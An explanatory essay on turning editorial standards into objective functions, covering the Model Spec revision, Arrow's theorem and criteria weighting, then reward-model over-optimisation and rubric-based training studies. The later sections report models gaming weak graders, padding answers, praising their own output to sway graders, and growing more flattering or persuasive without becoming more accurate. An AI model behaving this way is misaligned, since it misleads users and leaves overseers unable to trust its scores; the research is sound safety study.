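A written standard can consist of narrow rules, such as "no more than 300 words", or general values, such as "respect the reader's time". Anyone can check the rule, but it gives the wrong result when a question needs 500 words. The value covers that case and many others nobody has thought of, but the writer and the grader have to work out what it requires each time, and they may disagree.

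OpenAI moved some way from rules towards values on 29 October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Sadler found much the same problem with preset criteria.

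The revised Spec still contains many rules. For example, a model should approach questions objectively by default. A user can explicitly ask it to take a side, but it shouldn't take one just because it guesses the user would like that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users essentially the same. Mowshowitz considers even the five values "rules of action", in contrast to the emphasis on character in Anthropic's document for its model Claude.

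This division makes sense. Tastes in style vary, so a detailed rule will be wrong for many users, and a model that guesses badly does little harm. A model that guesses what people want to hear could mislead them without their noticing, so a firm rule is safer there. But what counts as style isn't always obvious. Mowshowitz objects that the deletions included "love humanity" and "be curious", which were whole sections of the old Spec and which few people would call matters of style.

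It is too early to say whether the values work better than the rules they replaced. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and it has not yet published results from the new training methods it is exploring.

General values also depend heavily on examples, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. The editor's choice of B over C is a weak lesson in honesty for the same reason, because B was also better in other ways. A more useful example would compare a draft that lists every doubt about the science but confuses the reader with one that omits a few doubts but is perfectly clear. Honesty favours the first and care for the reader may favour the second, and naming the two values doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other.

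## Combining criteria that conflict

A builder who has listed honesty and care for the reader as criteria still needs a rule for choosing between two drafts when one is more honest and the other shows more care. Scientists have a similar problem when they compare theories, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether any rule could solve it.

### Kuhn's five criteria

The best-known discussion is by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Kuhn thought a good theory agrees with existing observations (accuracy), doesn't contradict itself or other accepted theories (consistency), and has consequences well beyond the facts it was designed to explain (scope). It also brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated (simplicity) and leads to new discoveries (fruitfulness). He believed that scientists share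 these criteria, but that the criteria don't determine which theory to choose.

One of his examples was the choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy. Accuracy couldn't settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the time relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Predicting a planet's position took about the same amount of calculation in both, but to explain the general pattern of its motion Copernicus needed one circle and Ptolemy needed two.

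The philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that splitting simplicity into two criteria, ease of calculation and economy of mathematics, can remove this ambiguity. But somebody then has to weigh the two against each other, which is the harder problem. Kuhn held that two scientists could accept the same criteria, weight them differently and choose different theories without either being irrational. He wrote that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice", and an objective function is an algorithm of this kind.

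### Letting the criteria vote

Suppose the magazine has three answers to a new question, "What causes the tides?", and ranks them on three criteria.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

A builder who doesn't want to choose weights might give each criterion one vote. With three answers, A could then beat B on accuracy and completeness, B could beat C on accuracy and clarity, and C could beat A on clarity and completeness. No objective function f can reproduce these three results, because f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A) would make f(A) greater than itself.

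A knockout contest doesn't help. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. Whichever answer sits out the first round is the eventual winner, so the magazine prints an answer chosen by the order of the comparisons. (The editor's comparisons of the answers about the sky may have formed a cycle for the same reason.)

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He was thinking of voters who rank candidates, but Okasha put criteria in place of the voters and theories in place of the candidates. For the magazine, Arrow's four conditions on a rule are as follows:

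1. It produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria are.
2. If one answer beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
3. The overall order of two answers depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on where a third answer comes.
4. No criterion is a dictator, meaning that whichever answer does better on it always ranks higher overall.

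Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all four conditions.

Majority voting fails the first condition because it produces a cycle here instead of a ranking. Another common rule, which gives two points for first place and one for second, fails the third condition. On the rankings above, all three answers get three points. If a writer then ruins C, so that it comes last on every criterion, A rises to five points and B to four. This puts A ahead of B, although neither answer has changed.

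The fourth condition rules out ranking by accuracy and using the other criteria only to break ties. Some empiricist philosophers might accept such a rule for science, with fit to the data as the dictator. Okasha replies that real data contain errors, so a theory that fits every data point also fits the errors, and often predicts new data worse than a simpler theory. The magazine also has reason to reject the rule, since a tiny gain in accuracy would outweigh any loss of clarity.

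With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions, and Kuhn's own examples mostly involved two theories. That solution doesn't work for a computer choosing among thousands of answers. Asking for a winner instead of a full ranking doesn't help much either, since Okasha notes that similar impossibility results hold under reasonable assumptions.

Okasha's main point is that "no algorithm" can mean two opposite things. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable algorithms and no neutral way to choose among them. If Arrow's theorem applies to theory choice, there are no acceptable algorithms.

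### Rankings that can't occur

The philosopher Michael Morreau objected to the first condition. A rule for elections should work for any ballots, because voters could have had other preferences. But no experiment could change which of two theories is simpler. Fit can vary with the data, though not freely. For example, a straight line is a special case of a parabola, so the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best line.

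Morreau (2013) built a toy model of science with seven theories and two criteria in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*. Arrow's first condition would require a rule to handle more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 can occur in the model.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted Morreau's criticism but not the conclusion that it removed the threat from Arrow's theorem. Arrow's conditions can also conflict on much smaller sets of rankings, and Morreau hadn't shown that the sets found in science are small enough to avoid this. The economist John Weymark partly answered this by showing that some rule does meet the conditions when one criterion's ranking is fixed, the other's can vary and there are no ties. But under such a rule, a single criterion decides at least one pair among any three theories.

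Morreau's objection looks even stronger for the magazine than for science, because an answer's clarity, accuracy and completeness are all fixed once the editor has specified the readers. But Morreau also proved a second theorem, about rules that treat all answers alike, so that if A compares with B on each criterion exactly as C compares with D, both pairs get the same verdict. If such a rule uses only rankings, and every possible pattern of rankings among three answers turns up somewhere, then the rule must either have a dictator or sometimes fail to rank one answer above another that it beats on every criterion. An objective function is supposed to treat all answers alike, and a search through thousands of answers could easily turn up every pattern. The builder therefore needs more than rankings, whether or not Morreau's objection holds for science.

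### Scores instead of rankings

A ranking leaves out how far apart the answers are. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's problem largely comes from this loss of information. Suppose the editor gives each of the three answers marks out of ten. The marks agree with the earlier rankings, but the builder can now add them up.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness | Total, equal weights | Total, accuracy doubled | Total, clarity doubled |
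|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 26 | 20 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 25 | 27 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 23 | 25 |

Comparing totals removes the cycle, because numbers can't form one. C wins with equal weights, A wins if accuracy's weight is doubled, and B wins if clarity's is.

Numerical scores aren't enough unless they can also be compared between criteria, as Sen's result requires them to be between voters. A sum makes sense only if a point of accuracy is worth some definite amount of clarity. If the editor marks accuracy out of 100 and leaves the other marks alone, the equal-weight totals become 98 for A, 81 for B and 55 for C. This reverses the order, although nobody has changed their mind about any answer.

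Multiplying the scores requires less comparability between the criteria. The products are 135 for A, 126 for B and 216 for C, and marking accuracy out of 100 instead of 10 multiplies all three by ten, so the order stays the same. Okasha cites a theorem by Kai-yuen Tsui and Weymark that rules of this kind can meet Arrow's conditions when every scale has a true zero and no negative values. We then only need to compare percentage changes, such as a 10% loss of scope with a 15% gain in accuracy. But the choice of formula also affects the result. Doubling the weight of clarity in a product means squaring the clarity score, and C still wins, with 1,296 against 1,134 for B.

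Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that such scores are available for most of science. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters. But when biologists debated in the 1940s whether genes consist of protein or DNA, neither theory had parameters to count. Okasha largely agreed that Sen's escape works in some cases and not in others. The two still disagreed about whether criteria have to share a scale before anyone can combine them. Okasha seems to be right that they don't, as the product rule illustrates.

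Grades are a compromise between rankings and scores. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) has scientists grade each theory from "poor" to "excellent" on every criterion, using the same grades throughout. (*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* makes a similar proposal.) Infinitely many rules for combining these grades meet conditions much like Arrow's. One is to turn the grades into points and add them. Boyer-Kassem dislikes this because the points are arbitrary and a single mistaken grade always affects the total. Boyer-Kassem instead recommends Majority Judgment, which compares the theories' middle grades and uses the neighbouring grades only to break ties.

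If we treat the editor's marks as grades, the median grades are 5 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so B wins. B would still win if its completeness fell from 2 to 0. The median is useful when graders are careless or biased because it resists mistakes, but this also means that a fatal weakness on one criterion does not affect the result. A magazine that wants usable answers would also need a minimum mark for each criterion.

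### What would justify the weights

The effect of calling accuracy "twice as important" as clarity depends on the units used to measure each, so the editor can't justify the weights that way alone. A better justification starts from a purpose that all the criteria serve.

Statisticians who fit curves to data have to balance fit against simplicity. The Akaike criterion scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the logarithm by more than 1. This penalty is derived from an argument about how well the model will predict new data. The Bayesian information criterion is designed to find the most probable model instead, and with 1,000 data points it subtracts about 3.5 for each parameter. Both penalties are principled, but neither is right for every purpose.

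The magazine could decide that the purpose of an answer is to let readers explain the tides correctly a week later. It could then test readers on some published answers and fit the criteria's weights to the results. Fitting weights for three criteria would take about 45 to 60 answers by Dawes's rule of thumb. If the magazine cared more about enjoyment, the same procedure would probably give different weights, so somebody still has to choose the purpose.

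Where no outside measure exists, the editor can state exchange rates directly. How much clarity would they give up to raise B's accuracy from 7 to 8? If the answer is two points, accuracy should have twice the weight of clarity. The builder should then ask the same question about A, whose clarity is only 3. An editor who refuses to give up two points there doesn't have a fixed exchange rate, and no weighted sum will represent their standard. (Formal models of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust judgements and principles to fit each other, also need weights for their goals.)

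A weighted sum cannot represent some reasonable preferences. Suppose a fourth answer, D, scores 6 for accuracy, 6 for clarity and 5 for completeness. An editor might well choose D because it is the only answer with no mark below 5. But the average marks of A, B and C are 6.7 for accuracy, 6 for clarity and 5.3 for completeness, at least as high as D's on every criterion. Whatever the weights, at least one of the three will therefore have a higher total than D. An editor who wants D needs a different formula, such as one that compares the answers' lowest marks.

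Even when a weighted sum is suitable, small changes in the weights can change which answer wins. If clarity and completeness each have a weight of 1, C wins when the weight of accuracy is between 1 and about 1.33, B wins from there to 1.5, and A wins from 1.5 to 2. An editor who is sure only that accuracy deserves "a bit more" weight therefore can't tell which answer should win.

### Options that resist ranking

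Perhaps the editor can't name an exchange rate because none exists. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options really are incomparable, like the democratic country and the secure one, and that either choice is then rationally permissible.

Ruth Chang thinks many such options are comparable. She adds a fourth relation, "on a par", to better, worse and equal. Her best-known example compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Mozart was clearly more creative than some terrible painter, so he is comparable with that painter. A series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the terrible one up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Yet neither seems more creative, and a slight improvement in one wouldn't make him the more creative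 of the two, so they aren't equal. The argument resembles the sorites argument about concise answers, which is a reason for caution, although Chang denies that it depends on the same mistake.

A single score can't represent either Raz's view or Chang's, so the builder doesn't have to decide between them. One alternative is to rank one answer above another only when it scores higher under every acceptable set of weights, much as Fine counts a vague claim as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. If the acceptable weights for accuracy run from 1 to 1.2, C is still the best answer. If they run from 1 to 2, the system can't rank any of the three pairs, and it should report that.

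### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues for building this kind of restraint into AI systems that make important decisions about people's lives. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley relies on cycles in population ethics rather than Arrow's theorem, because the theorem's limits on comparing preferences may not apply to AI.

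One such cycle starts with a small, very happy population. A second population has the same people, each slightly happier, plus a huge number of others whose lives are just worth living. It doesn't seem worse than the first. A third has the same people as the second, but they all have equal welfare, at a level slightly above that of the added people in the second. It seems at least as good as the second to anyone who dislikes inequality. But everyone in the third has a life barely worth living, and most people think it is worse than the first. Better scores won't remove this conflict, because any complete ranking of populations that respects all of these judgements contains the cycle.

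Eckersley suggests treating such results as evidence that the objective should be uncertain. A system could leave some pairs unranked. In a cycle, it would have to leave at least two comparisons unranked, because ranking A over B and B over C commits it to ranking A over C.

Alternatively, the system could attach a probability to each comparison. Eckersley proves a limit on how well this can work, which the three answers about tides illustrate. In any ranking, at least one of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" must be false. The probabilities that they are false therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. Picking one of the three criteria at random and adopting its ranking achieves this limit, because each statement then has a 2/3 chance of being true.

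A system that is unsure how to weight its criteria, but maximises the average total, is still maximising an ordinary weighted sum. For example, if it thinks accuracy is equally likely to deserve a weight of 1 or 2, it chooses as if the weight were 1.5. Under Eckersley's more cautious rule, uncertainty can change what the system does. It chooses the option most likely to be best only if that option leads the next one by some margin, and otherwise asks a human. This is sensible for a hospital that allocates scarce treatment, but a magazine can choose at random instead.

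Probabilities make sense if a correct ranking exists but nobody knows it. If Raz is right about a particular pair, it has no correct order, and leaving it unranked is more accurate than giving each order a 50% chance. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others.

### No algorithm, or no unique one?

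Kuhn's argument supports only the conclusion that there is no unique algorithm. His scientists disagree because each weighs the criteria in a different but workable way. The stronger conclusion, that there is no algorithm at all, requires Arrow's theorem and its assumption that only rankings are available. Where the criteria allow comparable scores or shared grades, many rules meet the adapted conditions. Okasha accepts that avoiding Arrow's result in this way seems to bring back Kuhn's problem of having no unique algorithm.

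Further conditions can narrow the choice of rule without settling the weights. Boyer-Kassem proves that Majority Judgment is the only rule that meets the paper's full set of conditions, and applies it to plausible grades for the two astronomical systems. Ptolemy's system wins when the criteria have equal weight, but Copernicus's wins when simplicity has double weight. Still, no acceptable rule would prefer an answer that scores 3, 5 and 8 to answer C, which beats it on every criterion. And if people agree on a sufficiently definite purpose, such as predicting new data, there may be a good argument for one particular formula.

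The lack of a unique algorithm can even be useful. Kuhn pointed out that if nobody had found reasons other than accuracy to prefer Copernicus's system, Kepler would never have improved it. Likewise, a publisher unsure of the weights could run the search several times with different weights and let the editor choose among the winners.

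## What happens when a system is optimised against the standard

Once the publisher has chosen a formula for combining the criteria, the computer can search for answers that score highly. Even a formula that agrees with the editor on a hundred drafts by human writers may fail here, because the search will produce many other kinds of answer and choose between them by score alone.

### Why selection spoils a good measure

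A function that counts question marks might score human drafts fairly well, because writers who build an answer around a puzzle tend to ask more questions. But a system that maximised the count would submit a page of question marks. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

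A milder form of the problem affects even sensible measures. Suppose a proxy score equals an answer's real quality plus a random error unrelated to quality. The highest-scoring answers will tend to be good, but their errors will also tend to be in their favour. If quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread, on average half of an answer's lead over the average score comes from error, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. (In general, the share due to quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error.) The score therefore overstates the quality of the top answers, but choosing the higher-scoring answer is still worthwhile.

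Quality falls as the score rises only if something else goes wrong. The errors might occasionally be enormous, so that the highest scores consist almost entirely of error. Or the measure might track quality only among ordinary answers, as the question marks did. A check on a hundred drafts will almost certainly miss a flaw that affects one answer in a million, but a search through ten million answers will find about ten with that flaw. If the flaw raises the score, one of those answers may well score highest.

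### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the quality of its answers falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They generated 100,000 comparisons from it, trained smaller reward models on them, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They did this either by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

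With both methods the true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The curves had simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's answers have moved from those of the original model. The true score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues had worked out the best-of-n formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

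Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping earlier.

Since the "true" score came from another model, these curves don't directly measure human judgement, but the pattern has appeared elsewhere. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but the gains shrink with each round.

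A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs only roughly predicts the results of training against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* notes that several earlier evaluations already treated accuracy and training results separately. The model that agreed with readers on 78% of story pairs could still be a poor target for training a system that writes stories.

### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

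Anyone can read what a rubric rewards, so it may seem safer than a reward model. In the Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well rubrics work when a model is trained against them. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. The reward was the weighted score the editor's rubric uses. They ran each training twice, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else.

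A panel of three more powerful models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics to test whether the gains were real. The panel had no influence on the training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

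Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

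By the end of the medical training with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the model's apparent new successes were ones that no panel member accepted. This share could rise just because real improvements were running out, but the total scores also suggest that the model was exploiting the grader. The weak grader's score kept rising until almost the end of training, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36.

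Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers kept out of the training, declined similarly. With the weak grader, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper reports this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its figures give 19%. With the strong grader, the score peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. When the researchers repeated the medical training under the weak grader with models two and four times as large, the share of rejected credits again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

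The researchers used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the specific one required. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. At the magazine, a comparable mistake would be to credit an answer with "uses the theories to work on a puzzle" because it opens by calling dreams puzzling.

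### A well-graded rubric that rewards worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues next tested whether the rubrics measured the right things. They compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with the original model's answers on 500 questions. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

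| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things to include, such as particular facts, safety warnings and formatting, and only 8.6% on things to avoid, such as false claims. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might be misleading or bloated. This is similar to Sadler's objection to preset criteria.

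For example, the editor's rubric for the dream question gives weights of 5, 3 and 2 to the desired properties and 4 to avoiding the fault. A plain answer like draft A, which lacks only the puzzle, scores 11/14. A padded answer that has all three desired properties but presents a guess as a fact somewhere in its extra paragraphs scores 10/14. If the editor deletes the fault criterion, the padded answer scores 10/10 and the plain one 7/10.

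Reducing the weight of the fault can have the same effect. The plain answer wins only if the fault weighs more than 3, the weight of the puzzle that the plain answer lacks. If the editor's rubric were as lopsided as the medical ones, the fault would weigh about 1, so the plain answer would lose.

The study doesn't prove that the lopsided weights caused the padding, because the researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the padding disappeared. They also compared the same two models on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. They consider the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's better balance between things to include and things to avoid. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall in the overall rating, because the model's training was the same as before and the judges who gave those ratings saw no rubric.

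The study's judges were all models too, which matters most for the comparison between the strong grader and the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the models against about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject. The panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100, and the strong grader scored 80. When the strong grader and the panel disagree, the grader may well be right about as often as the panel. The weak grader looks worse, with scores of 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

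Even the judges without a rubric had some criteria, since they were instructed to mark down padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. Most readers would probably agree with these criteria, but they favour the original model. The researchers also ran each training setup only once. Even so, the direction of the result is believable, because the answers became much longer and all three judges rated them less accurate.

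### Answers optimised to seem right

The publisher could avoid the rubric's omissions by optimising for answers that seem right to readers. That is a reasonable target for a joke, but for an explanation of dreams, readers' approval is only a proxy for accuracy. A system can raise approval by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used feedback-based training on language models that answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. People had a few minutes to check each answer. They approved more answers after the training, but no more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Those models are now old and the checkers had little time, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or more careful checking.

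In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause. Later that year Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

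Users' ratings may not reveal the harm. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship, yet rated its answers as better. Training on more ratings of the same kind would have made the problem worse.

The magazine could instead test whether readers can work out what each theory predicts. A system could learn to coach readers for that test too, but it would have to teach them something about the theories. A sleep researcher should still check the facts, because readers can also learn a false theory.

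### Stronger graders, early stopping and quantilisers

In Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs, using a stronger grader reduced the fall in overall quality, as judged without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even the science model trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model. A better grader applies the rubric more faithfully, but that doesn't make up for anything the rubric leaves out.

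Stopping training early takes fewer resources, provided someone knows when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this that doesn't need the panel. They showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely the same model would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. The gap between the answers' likelihood with and without the rubric shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. When the gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria.

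In all four runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping there lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for training to the end. So the method works, but the benefit is small. The method also relies on the rubric being right. In the medical run with the strong grader, the signal kept improving almost to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

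Quantilisers limit the search itself. They rank a set of ordinary answers by the proxy score and pick one at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the idea, which comes from its researcher Jessica Taylor. She was concerned about systems that maximise an incomplete objective, such as one that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

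A quantiliser limits how much selection can raise the risk of a bad answer. Suppose one ordinary answer in 10,000 is disastrous in a way that the proxy misses, and q is 1%. In the worst case, every disaster is in the top 1%, so one in 100 of those answers is disastrous. The quantiliser has then multiplied the risk by 1/q, or 100, which is the most it can. The same bound applies to expected harm. A maximiser has no such limit, because if a disaster has the highest score, the maximiser chooses it every time.

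Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The best of 100 random answers can be a disaster only if at least one of the 100 is, and the chance of that is at most 1% if no more than one answer in 10,000 is a disaster. But for a search of 60,000 answers, the largest that Gao and colleagues tried, the guarantee is useless unless disasters are rarer than one in 60,000.

The bound also doesn't help with common faults. If a fifth of ordinary answers are padded, every answer in the top 1% could be padded without violating the bound. A quantiliser would be a sensible precaution against a rare disaster such as a libellous answer, but the rubric itself has to deal with padding.

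### Criteria for faults

An obvious remedy for padding is to add criteria for faults. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing such criteria made no difference, but a language model had written theirs in advance. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, tested criteria for faults that had appeared in a model's answers. They trained a small model to write video scripts, with eight scripts for each request. The training used only the differences between scores, so a criterion could no longer affect it once all eight scripts got full marks. RARE therefore replaced up to three such criteria at a time and kept the rest.

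In one case, all eight scripts included everything the request asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script scored zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues compared replacement criteria that rewarded good qualities with ones that penalised observed flaws. On 596 new requests, rewarding qualities raised the average score by 1.98 points out of 100 over fixed rubrics, penalising flaws raised it by 3.82, and mixing the two raised it by 2.65. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, so the scores may be biased towards scripts that matched its own judgements of quality. But in a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts, five computer science doctoral students also preferred the flaw-based version. By majority vote, they chose it in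 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric version in 13, and the other nine were ties or unresolved.

This is the best evidence here that criteria for faults help, although video scripts are very different from medical advice. The weight on faults can also be too high. In the editor's rubric, if the fault had a weight above 10, a blank page would score higher than the padded answer.

### Rubrics revised during training

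RARE is one of several recent methods that rewrite the rubric as the model changes. Another is OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They point to a trick that is hard to foresee. Models trained on rubrics may start to praise their own answers, with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and this often persuades the grader that the advice is relevant. OnlineRubrics compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. A language model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight extra criteria per question. They report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

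They also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If an answer's true value is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, each training step pushes the model in a slightly wrong direction. The error is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion that belongs to the true standard lowers this limit, but the argument doesn't cover criteria that don't belong.

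Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, applied a similar idea to a model that searches the web and writes long reports. A language model first writes criteria based on search results, and these criteria stay in place throughout training. As training proceeds, it adds criteria for new strengths and faults in the answers, such as copying whole passages from sources to make the citations look accurate. The system then keeps the added criteria on which the current answers' scores differ most. Reinforcement learning improved the model by 6.4 to 16 points on four tests, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the revised rubrics may account for only part of the improvement.

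There is little evidence that revising rubrics helps by itself. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, compared fixed rubrics with rubrics that a separate, untrained model kept revising. Revision raised the average score across five tests by 0.3 points with a smaller model and 0.02 with a larger one. When Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to video scripts, it scored 1.6 points below fixed rubrics. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics* (a different system), ran OnlineRubrics on HealthBench and found it slightly worse than fixed rubrics with one model and far worse with another.

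In each of these papers the researchers' own method performed best, and they may have put less effort into the rival methods. The rivals' poor results are still plausible, because a criterion can separate answers without being related to quality, as "opens with an anecdote" would for most sets of drafts. A revised rubric is likely to help only if something keeps such criteria out.

### What anchors a changing rubric

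A system that may rewrite its own rubric needs something fixed, or it could drift towards whatever is easy to score. The methods differ in what they keep fixed.

| Method | What limits the changes |
|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics (Rezaei and colleagues) | The original criteria stay in the rubric |
| DR Tulu (Shao and colleagues) | Criteria based on search results stay in the rubric |
| RARE (Tian and colleagues) | Only criteria that every current answer fully meets can change |
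| EvoRubrics (Ding and colleagues) | New rubrics earn a reward for resembling ones written in advance |
| EvoRubric (Guan and colleagues) | Starting criteria stay, and a frozen copy of the original model checks new ones |

In Ding and colleagues' EvoRubrics, one copy of a model writes answers and another writes rubrics. The rubric-writer earns rewards for criteria that distinguish between the answers, cover different qualities and help to improve the answers. To test what happens without an anchor, the researchers removed every reference to the rubrics written in advance. They trained on HealthBench questions and evaluated on harder HealthBench questions and three other tests.

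| Test | Original model | Fixed rubrics | EvoRubrics | EvoRubrics, untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard questions | 22.5 | 27.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| RaR-Medicine | 56.0 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 41.7 |
| FollowBench | 47.8 | 32.5 | 53.9 | 34.5 |
| MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | 7.8 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

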